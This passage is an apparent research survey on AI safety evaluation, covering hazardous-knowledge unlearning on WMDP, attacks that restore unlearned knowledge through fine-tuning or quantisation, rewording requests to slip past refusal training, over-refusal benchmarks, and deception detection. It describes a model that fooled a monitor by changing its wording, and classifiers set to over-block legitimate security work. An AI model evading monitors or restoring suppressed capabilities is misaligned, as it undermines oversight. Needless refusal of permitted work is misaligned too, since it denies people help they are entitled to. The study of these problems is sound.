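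RMU lowers overall MMLU scores only slightly, but the losses are larger in the subjects closest to the hazardous knowledge. The edited model retained general biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security, and Li and colleagues conclude that the method "unlearns too much". They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model.

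### What a multiple-choice score rewards

A model that has no knowledge of virology and a model that stops working properly when it sees the word "virus" can both score about 25% on WMDP, because both are guessing among four answers. A developer can therefore get a low score by disrupting the model whenever the subject comes up, without finding the hazardous facts.

RMU appears to work largely in this way. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports that RMU is highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the activations for all later tokens are distorted too. Consistent with this, Thaker and colleagues made an unlearned model much less accurate on ordinary questions by adding "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong option.

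*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as collapsing everything in the forget set to a single point. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces RMU's random vector with a direction associated with truthful answers. Unlearning still worked by the usual measures, and the models also did better on a test of truthfulness. Where the activations end up apparently matters little for the WMDP score, as long as they leave their original place. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU's random direction as unselective and limits the push to the features that matter most for the hazardous text.

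These results only partly support the design claim. RMU does what a multiple-choice test rewards, and the same team built the method and the test. But Li and colleagues had another reason to change activations, since earlier research had shown that this could control a model's behaviour, so they might have chosen the same method with a different test.

A model can also answer many of the test's questions correctly without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 64% to 31%, well below that 46%. If the original model relied on such cues, part of the drop may come from losing test-taking ability rather than knowledge of biology.

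### Knowledge that came back

The Center for AI Safety says on its web page *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", unlike training a model to refuse. The original experiments gave some support for this. Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recover the right answers, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automatic search for prompts that would extract an answer. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but on the unlearned model it still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. They tried this search on only one question from each of two subjects.

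People who can inspect or change the weights have been more successful at recovering unlearned knowledge. The informal 2024 research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that a simple change to an RMU model recovered about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on biology and 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. RMU had therefore suppressed much of the knowledge without removing it. The rest may have been removed, or this change may have been unable to recover it.

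In reply to the note, one of the WMDP researchers said it was unclear whether RMU should still count as unlearning. The researcher added that the WMDP paper had mainly considered attackers who reach a model through a company's servers and never see its weights. The paper acknowledged that RMU does not stop people from retraining a downloaded model to recover the knowledge.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that further training easily undoes RMU's unlearning because RMU mostly shifts activations along the directions in which they already vary most, and changes in those directions are easy to reverse. The paper proposes limiting the shift to directions in which activations vary little.

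Even training on harmless text can restore the hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that makes a model's activations on harmful text as different as possible from the original ones. Ordinary further training on Wikitext quickly undid it. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might therefore restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

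Compression can have the same effect. Developers often store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 possible values, so that a model needs less memory. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, explain that unlearning usually spreads tiny changes over billions of weights, and that rounding to the nearest allowed value wipes most of them out. They estimate the largest typical change per weight as

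$$|\Delta| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{nF}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how much worse the model may become on the retain set, $n$ is the number of weights that change, and $F$ measures how sensitive the retain set is to them. For a model with 8 billion weights, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $F = 1$, the limit is about 0.0000022. The gap between neighbouring allowed values is about 0.00084, or 380 times as large.

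In tests on WMDP biology, methods based on gradient ascent lost part of their effect under compression. The paper gives the largest recovery in accuracy as 5 percentage points in one place and 6 to 7 in another. Methods such as NPO mostly survived compression, but at their standard settings they had reduced accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, so there was little to reverse.

Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, looks for the part of the network most responsible for the hazardous answers and changes about 3.2% of the weights. It avoids the weights that matter most to the retain set, then enlarges each remaining change until the rounding used in compression no longer erases it. After compression, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell by a further 4 points instead of recovering, and the MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original.

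That result is hard to reconcile with the formula. If $F$ were about 1, enlarging the changes in 3.2% of the weights to the full gap would cause about 4,500 times the permitted damage. Either these weights affect performance on the retain set far less than the estimate assumes, or the formula is only a rough guide. The team also did not test RMU, so the results do not show how it behaves under compression.

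### Leaving hazardous text out of training

If knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, a developer could try to prevent the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology.

The filter's first stage searched the training data for documents that contained at least two terms from a list, which a language model had extracted from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two and were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, selected which of the rest to remove. The full process took about a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation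 needed to train the model.

The researchers also built a stricter filter that skips the classifier and discards everything the keyword search finds. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. Many of those documents must have been harmless, but the researchers say they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

To reduce the effect of guessing, the team dropped WMDP questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a harder version of the test, in which a program scores each option separately and the model never sees them together. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They scored above chance on ordinary multiple choice, where circuit breaking reduced accuracy slightly more than filtering did.

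The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities, including high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of that comparison because these subjects overlap too much with WMDP, so the result does not show how much filtering reduces ability in the legitimate fields closest to the hazard, where RMU caused the largest losses.

The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, while earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is a modest amount of training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good text, since experts had to help assemble the WMDP collection and truly dangerous material would be harder to obtain.

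When a prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions that they could not answer from memory. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the team recommends combining it with filtering. No combination withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

The researchers also trained the models on documents containing false biology, but this did little to keep WMDP scores down and often raised the scores of filtered models. In theory, the documents could not have taught the models correct answers. The team suspects that they made the models familiar enough with the field to exploit clues in the wording of the questions. If so, a model could still improve its score on the team's revised version of the test without learning the correct biology.

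Other researchers had filtered toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works differently for knowledge and for behavioural tendencies. Precise scientific facts appear in a small number of documents, so removing those documents can leave a model without the facts. But a model can insult someone or agree to a harmful request without knowing any rare facts, and seeing bad examples may help it recognise what to avoid. If this explanation is right, success in filtering out biology knowledge would not carry over to toxicity or, presumably, to deception.

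Filtering also withholds the knowledge from every user. Developers could instead confine hazardous knowledge to weights that they can later delete. In gradient routing, a technique introduced in 2024, hazardous text updates only a reserved part of the network during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public model and keep a complete copy for approved users. Someone still has to label the text, which requires deciding what counts as hazardous biology.

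### Marking hazardous text instead of deleting it

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) argues that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the material it is refusing to provide. Its method, Token Inoculation, further trains a finished chat model on WMDP's biology papers, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. It then trains the model on 2,000 questions about the same material, teaching it to give the hazardous answer when the marker is present and, for 500 of those questions, also to refuse when the marker is absent. The company running the model never inserts the marker for public users, so they get the refusal.

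A program scores each sentence by comparing it with two groups of keywords, one about manipulating organisms and the other about clinical care, and marks about 40% of the sentences based on their scores. One marked sentence shown in the paper lists the immune cells that keep a common virus under control, which is ordinary immunology. The researchers acknowledge that the score depends on wording and could be more accurate.

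On Qwen2.5-14B, the main model tested, Token Inoculation reduced accuracy on WMDP biology from 79.2% to 17.9%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The model kept 93% of its original score on MMLU questions about biology, virology and non-scientific subjects. RMU came close, reducing WMDP accuracy to 22.9% and keeping 91% of the MMLU score. Training the model only to refuse reduced WMDP accuracy to 1.9% but kept just 60% of the MMLU score. Across the five models tested, Token Inoculation reduced accuracy on hazardous questions to between 17% and 30% and kept between 78% and 101% of the MMLU score.

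The differences are clearer when the models have to write their own answers. Other language models judged the responses, and the table counts a response as usable if at least one of three judges found practical detail in it:

| Model | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: usable detail | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
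| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training only | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0.0% |

RMU almost never refuses, and 91% of its answers to hazardous questions are wrong. Some of these wrong answers still contain usable detail, which a multiple-choice test would miss. Refusal training gives away the least hazardous information, so it would suit an operator who didn't mind losing much of the model's usefulness in virology. Token Inoculation preserves more of that usefulness but still refuses almost a third of ordinary virology questions. It also had an advantage in this comparison, because Lee and colleagues retrained it for written answers but tested RMU without retraining it.

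To find out whether knowledge really makes refusals more precise, the researchers varied the share of correct answers in the marked training questions from 30% to 100%. They measured selectivity as

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of benign questions refused}}{\text{share of hazardous questions refused}}$$

which is 1 if the model refuses only hazardous questions and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often. Models that could answer more of the hazardous questions with the marker present were also more selective without it. The correlation across 24 training runs was 0.54, which is moderate.

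Lee and colleagues compared models that learned correct answers with models that learned false ones. They showed that misinformation can make refusals less precise. They did not test a model that had never encountered the subject, and ignorance might have a different effect.

### Protecting the neighbouring subject

Ronchetti tries to prevent damage to benign knowledge by restricting which changes unlearning can make. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning starts from pairs of similar questions, one harmless and one hazardous. It runs 2,076 of the harmless ones through the model and finds the main directions in which their activations vary. If the columns of a matrix $V$ hold these directions, the method replaces any proposed change to the weights, $\Delta W$, with

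$$\Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For an activation $h$ made up entirely of the protected directions, $VV^{\top}h = h$, so the change has no effect on it. In the layers that the method edits, the protected directions take up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which leaves plenty of room to unlearn. The version that does best at reducing harmful answers then applies gradient ascent to hazardous text within that room.

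Qwen3.5-4B went from answering 17.9% of hazardous requests to answering 1.5%, and it still answered all 519 harmless test questions. These figures count every answer, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity fell only slightly, from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly makes the model more likely to refuse and leaves the underlying facts in place. The method had almost no effect on SmolLM3-3B, which rarely refused anything before the method was applied.

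On another model, Granite-4.2-3B, WMDP accuracy did fall substantially, from 38.4% to 28.1%. But its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%, so the protection did not cover general knowledge.

The paper also reports that 100 steps of further training failed to restore the hazardous knowledge in Qwen. But after unlearning, Qwen answered only about 25 fewer of the 1,987 questions correctly, so there was very little to restore. A stronger test would start with a model that had lost much more of that knowledge.

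### Removing knowledge or refusing to share it

Whether to remove knowledge or train the model to refuse to share it depends heavily on who has the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing, and could insert Token Inoculation's marker themselves. Lee and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the model stays on a company's servers. O'Brien and colleagues focused mainly on downloadable models, for which filtering has the best evidence so far.

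When a model runs on a company's servers, keeping the knowledge lets virologists and security engineers use it. Li and colleagues themselves warn that unlearning cybersecurity may harm defenders as much as attackers, and they suggest offering the original model to approved users. Removal would still protect the company if someone got around the model's refusals or stole its weights.

The two sides also seem to disagree about whether a model needs dangerous knowledge to behave safely. Lee and colleagues say such knowledge helps a model refuse selectively, whereas O'Brien and colleagues obtained safer models by withholding it. Both findings can be true, because a model that cannot answer a question does not need to refuse it. They would conflict when a user supplies a hazardous document and asks for help with it, because a filtered model could use the document but might be worse at recognising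 why it should refuse. Neither team tested how selectively a filtered model refuses in that situation.

Removal is also harder to establish. Xu and colleagues note that a model's refusal to answer is not enough to show that the knowledge is gone. A failed attempt to recover the knowledge is not enough either, because a better attempt might succeed. Even O'Brien and colleagues, whose models never saw most of the hazardous text, say their tests give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could recover.

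### WMDP as a convenient target

WMDP was expensive to create, but using it now takes little work. A researcher can download the questions and the forget set, score a model automatically and compare the result with published figures for RMU. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still used WMDP's papers as the forget set, Wikitext as the retain set and multiple-choice accuracy as the score. One of its two models was Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues had used in 2024. Researchers similarly continue to use old versions of Stable Diffusion to test the removal of nudity.

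WMDP has also influenced how researchers build their methods. O'Brien and colleagues took their filter's keywords from WMDP's forget set, tried to restore the filtered knowledge by training on the same documents, and measured the result with WMDP's questions. The recovery test was demanding because the attacker trained on the papers behind the questions. This reliance on WMDP also means that the results provide little evidence about hazards its experts left out. The team states that it adopted the existing benchmark as its target and did not try to define the boundary of acceptable knowledge.

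Still, WMDP is a much better stand-in for dangerous knowledge than a novel or an invented author. Its questions concern real science, and the check with 122 private questions is evidence of construct validity that few safety benchmarks have. Some of its weaknesses have practical remedies, such as asking for written answers, removing questions that a model can guess, and testing virology separately instead of averaging it into MMLU. Testing a method on a hazard outside WMDP would take more work because a team would need new experts, new questions and a new collection of papers.

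## Refusing plainly harmful requests and answering dual-use ones

Developers have usually trained chatbots to refuse requests for dangerous knowledge rather than removing that knowledge from them. The best-known tests of refusal use requests whose wording makes the harm obvious. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in July 2023 together with an automated attack on chatbots, contains about 500 instructions, such as to write a bomb-making tutorial. HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, has 400 items. About half are direct requests for something harmful, a quarter set such a request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text.

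Refusal is always the right response on both tests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A model can also do well by classifying requests as harmful or harmless before assessing what an answer might contain. Similarly, many researchers who used AdvBench counted a reply as a refusal if it included a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

Over-refusal tests gave the first sign of this approach's drawback. XSTest (2024) includes safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. OR-Bench (2025) tests for the same fault on a larger scale. A model can improve on AdvBench by refusing more requests of every kind, and the loss shows up only when somebody also asks it harmless questions.

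In these tests, each request still has one correct verdict, comply or refuse. The tests can show that a developer has drawn the line between the two in the wrong place, but a question about how a virus spreads may not have a single correct verdict, because a general answer could be fine and a detailed one dangerous.

### Whether refusal is a single trait

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a HarmBench score measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. They applied methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, to results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford that includes HarmBench. The average pass rate on HarmBench was 67%. On three other HELM Safety datasets that also test refusal, the averages were between 92% and 94%, too high to separate the models.

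Their main test asks whether one number per model can explain which requests it passes. In the simplest version, model $i$ passes request $j$ with probability

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's tendency to refuse, $b_j$ is the difficulty of the request, and $a_j$ is how sharply the request separates strong models from weak ones. If $\theta_i$ equals $b_j$, the chance is 50%. If it is higher by 1 and $a_j$ is 2, the chance is 88%. The researchers fitted this model and several rivals to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest.

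A version with three traits per model, one each for direct requests, requests in a scenario and copyright, predicted the hidden responses better than any version with one trait. Its log-loss was 0.258, against 0.322 for the best single-trait version, even though it had fewer parameters to fit. The typical probability it gave to the response that occurred was about 77%, compared with about 72% for the single-trait version.

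Copyright explains much of the separation. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text, which has little to do with recognising danger. The traits for direct requests and scenarios correlated at 0.785, while the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. With the copyright items removed, using two traits still gave better predictions than using one, but raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%.

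The other test compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If refusal were a single trait, two models with equal overall ability should be equally likely to pass any given request, whoever built them. But the likelihood differed by developer on 13 of the 398 usable requests. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on each of the three kinds of request, only one request still showed a difference. This fits the idea that the total score mixes different behaviours, although separate matching can also hide real differences between the developers.

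HarmBench's total is therefore a poor measure of any one trait. But a correlation of 0.785 is high, and a ranking of models based only on the non-copyright items would be mostly right. The audit also depends on HELM's scoring, in which two language models judged each reply and the researchers counted it as a pass only if both gave full marks. The audit doesn't cover dual-use questions, because HarmBench consists of requests that a model should refuse.

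### A test that rewards constant suspicion

R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise danger in the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The model reads a record of an agent's actions and labels it safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a rule requiring no judgement scores well on the benchmark.

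The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's recall and precision in finding unsafe records. A rule that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of records that are unsafe, $\pi$. Its score is then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, so labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

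The comparison is starker between two models that both beat the rule or came level with it. The figures marked "about" follow from the accuracy rates that Wang and colleagues report:

| Judge | Unsafe records caught | Safe records recognised | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 0.690 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 100% | 4% | about 0.70 |
| o3-mini | about 55% | 97% | 0.702 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 84% | 86% | about 0.85 |

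Llama-3.1-8B called almost everything unsafe and o3-mini almost never raised a false alarm, yet their scores are practically the same. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of unsafe items caught and the percentage of safe items passed, differs much more, at 52% for Llama-3.1-8B and 76% for o3-mini. Labeling every item unsafe would give 50%.

Llama-3.1-8B also had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. That score does not separate refusing from failing, so a small model may look safe partly because it cannot finish the task. Models that resist harmful tasks need not misjudge harmless ones, at least in this group of models. The audit found a trade-off between the two among the first seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the correlation among all 18 was 0.02.

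### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI changed its training because of requests that fit neither category. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two prompts that ask for the same details of an electrical circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic material. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". OpenAI's o3, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the first in full and refused the second. The material is common in fireworks, so neither prompt proves bad intent, and an attacker could get the information by wording the request as an exercise.

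Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, moves the decision from the request to the answer. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, each response receives the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the response is and $s$ is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed recipe scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a general explanation scores 0.5 and 1, and a curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.09, 0.5 and 0.1, so training favours the explanation. Had OpenAI added the scores instead, the recipe would have earned 1.0, and a sufficiently helpful answer could have made up for being dangerous. Multiplication rules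 that out, since a severe violation has $s = 0$ and earns nothing.

Indirect help counts as helpfulness, so a refusal that points a fireworks technician to the manufacturer's data sheet is rewarded more than one that only apologises. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match, so that the test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model may, for instance, describe in broad terms how car thieves work. Stated intent still matters, and the model refuses to give even general information to someone who announces a plan to blow up a building.

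To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from real ChatGPT use and collected four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and on malicious prompts the difference was more than one point on a four-point scale.

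That last gain comes partly from how the scale is defined. It gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and gives safety education or a useful alternative a higher one, so a model trained to add them will score better almost automatically. The human ratings are more persuasive, because the raters never saw OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, they judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It also gave a third fewer answers that they rated clearly unsafe.

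Biology was one of the main reasons for the change, but in the controlled comparison the two versions were equally safe on 620 prompts related to biological risk. The new version was about half a point more helpful. On the same prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, GPT-5 is also a more capable model with different training data, so safe completion cannot explain the whole difference.

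The controlled experiment is unusually good evidence for the transfer claim. With the same amount of safety training, a method built for dual-use requests handled them better than one built around plainly harmful requests. Few comparisons between image-erasure methods are as well controlled. The experiment's weakness is that OpenAI designed the dual-use method, wrote the policy and built the automatic graders.

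Other researchers have moved in the same direction while still using refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe and informative responses. It proposes a method that keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but improves what the model writes when it refuses.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Safe completion works when leaving out detail removes most of the danger and keeps most of the value. In cyber security, legitimate users often need the detail. A company that wants to check whether a software update has fixed a security flaw may have to attack its own system with a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker wants the same program, so grading the answer doesn't help distinguish the two uses.

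Suppose 1,000 people, 20 of them attackers and 980 defenders, ask for an exploit in identical words. A filter that uses only the text of the request must block all of them or none, however good it is. If the company can verify 900 of the defenders and mistakenly approves one attacker, it can answer those 901 people and refuse the other 99, of whom 80 are defenders and 19 are attackers.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could precede either a repair or an attack, and acknowledges that earlier restrictions had hindered good-faith work. The company began to offer fewer interruptions to users who verified their identity. In April it extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model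 for vetted users. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who may use them.

By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses differ between them. Asked for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes and tests the exploit. It declines if that defender then asks it to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the test. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is meant to be more permissive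 than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it added classifiers that sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. The groups in between cover work that security professionals do every day but attackers also do, such as trying to break into a system, which is called penetration testing when the owner has given permission. Anthropic writes that the legitimate case is distinguished by "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It blocked the riskier part of this work for everyone until it could restrict access to people it trusted.

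Anthropic also set the filter to block requests that only might be dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, made it wider than on earlier models, and accepts that it will block some harmless requests. A developer that cannot tell attackers from defenders can still choose which mistake to make more often, and Anthropic deliberately chose to over-refuse, which turns away more defenders.

Anthropic's later changes gave some defenders access again. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced products that run a stronger model in the background and return only a defined result, such as a suggested repair. The user cannot ask that model for an exploit. This approach is closer to safe completion than to identity checks, because it restricts the kind of output regardless of who is asking.

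Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered three tiers since October for people who need to work with a model directly. Individuals with a government identity document can apply for the lowest, which covers work such as analysing malicious software. Only organisations can apply for penetration testing, and an in-house testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The highest tier, for testing systems such as power grids, is limited to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews applications with the US government. Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

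To get verified, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to produce certificates, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work. Approved users may still run into blocks. An attacker could also take over a verified account, which is presumably why both companies demand stronger login security. Like refusal training, verification offers little protection once anyone can download the model. OpenAI illustrates its levels with sample responses but gives no figures for attackers stopped or defenders wrongly refused, so outsiders cannot yet compare verification with the methods it supplements.

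### Withholding models until the filters improve

Users without verified access still use the general model behind a filter, and when the filter fails to catch a harmful request, the consequences are more serious with a stronger model. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage but conflates the pause with a separate delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) explains that the six-week delay applied to the pretraining of the next model and was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

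*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how developers test them. The pause puts that view into practice, because a filter's performance now helps decide when a product goes on sale. It also gives a company a commercial reason to find that its filter is good enough. A company could easily reach that finding with a test made only of obvious attacks, since a filter can catch every request for ransomware and still misjudge a penetration tester's request.

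### Whether benchmarks or deployment changed the methods

The dates are consistent with real use steering developers away from refusal, but not with benchmarks having steered them towards it in the first place. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before AdvBench came out. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's policy at that launch was already to refuse outright any request that too closely resembled one for help with wrongdoing. Refusal training and refusal tests probably both arose because plainly harmful requests are the easiest to write down and to agree about.

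The tests may still have helped to keep the approach in place, though nobody has shown that a laboratory delayed a better method because of them. By 2026, models scored too similarly on three of HELM's four refusal datasets for the results to distinguish them, and a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen little left to fix. Like most of the 210 safety benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review, the datasets give credit for a pass but none for a careful partial answer.

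There is more direct evidence that deployment led companies to correct their methods. OpenAI tested safe completion on prompts from its own users, and both companies explain their access programmes by citing legitimate work that their safeguards had blocked. Over-refusal tests also played some part, since the safe-completion paper cites several. These are the companies' own accounts, and the companies had other motives, since security firms are paying customers and rivals were offering those firms similar tools.

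The history supports a version of the design claim in which the harm matters more than the benchmark. OpenAI changed what it rewarded when its concern moved from bomb recipes to dual-use biology. In cyber security, the answer was as ambiguous as the request, so both companies looked outside the conversation for information about the user. Each change followed from asking what a developer would need to know to recognise the harm, which developers never had to ask when using AdvBench.

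This kind of correction depends on somebody noticing the mistake. A security engineer whose request is blocked knows immediately and can complain, switch to a competitor or apply for verification, while a user who receives a false but convincing answer may have no reason to complain.

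## Detecting deception

Developers cannot count on deceived users to complain, so researchers have tried to build detectors, which need to be tested on examples of deception. Confirmed cases of a model deceiving someone for its own ends are rare, so most researchers use substitutes that are easier to produce and label: models that follow an instruction to lie, models that play a dishonest character, and models trained to misbehave on a cue.

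### Belief, statement and aim

Whether a model is deceiving someone depends on what it believes, what it states and what it is trying to achieve. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the usual definition of lying, under which a model with belief $B$ lies if it makes a statement $S \neq B$ and intends the receiver to believe $S$. Comparing $S$ with $B$ measures honesty, while comparing $B$ with the truth, $T$, measures accuracy. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is honest but inaccurate. If it believes the capital is Canberra but answers "Sydney" to mislead a user, it is lying, even though its belief is accurate.

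*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts any false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, even if the model does not aim to deceive. This makes lies easier to label, but it also covers an actor reciting a line he knows is false. Deception can also happen without a false statement, as when a seller keeps quiet about a defect. The MASK benchmark excludes such omissions.

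A detector that reads only the output cannot tell whether $S$ differs from $B$. One of the seven datasets in Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, demonstrates this. Researchers first question a model without pressure to find out whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question from WMDP. They then show it the question and ask only whether it knows the answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset contains 190 cases in which Llama-3.3-70B replied "I do not know the answer." The model did know the answer in 78 of these cases and did not in the other 112.

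A detector that has access only to the reply must give all 190 the same score. Adding the question helps only if the detector can determine what information this particular model has. The best overall detector on Liars' Bench, a language model that judged whole transcripts, could not detect these lies.

### Why labelled examples are scarce

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators through its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes, and Smith and colleagues want detectors for this last kind of deception.

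An observer can tell the dog from the poker player by changing what the audience believes. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner is probably not reasoning about the owner's mind. The equivalent test for a language model can be hard to design. Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language. This fooled the monitor, but the model may have planned it or may have been repeating a habit that training had reinforced.

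Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case it was honest when it called itself Qwen.

Observers can usually assume that an animal has a motive such as hunger and infer a belief from what it does, but with a language model they are unsure of both the motive and the belief. A chatbot that only talks takes no actions that could contradict its words.

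### Instructed lies and the linear probe

The easiest way to obtain a labelled lie is to instruct a model to tell one. The prompt supplies the label, so researchers don't have to infer the model's intent. But a user who asks for a falsehood is not deceived by it, and the model lies only because it was told to.

Researchers mostly use instructed lies to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Like an erasure method that needs a name and a substitute, a probe needs a convenient contrast to learn from. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the usual procedure, which Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, introduced in 2025:

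1. Take a simple statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Place it after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and then after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
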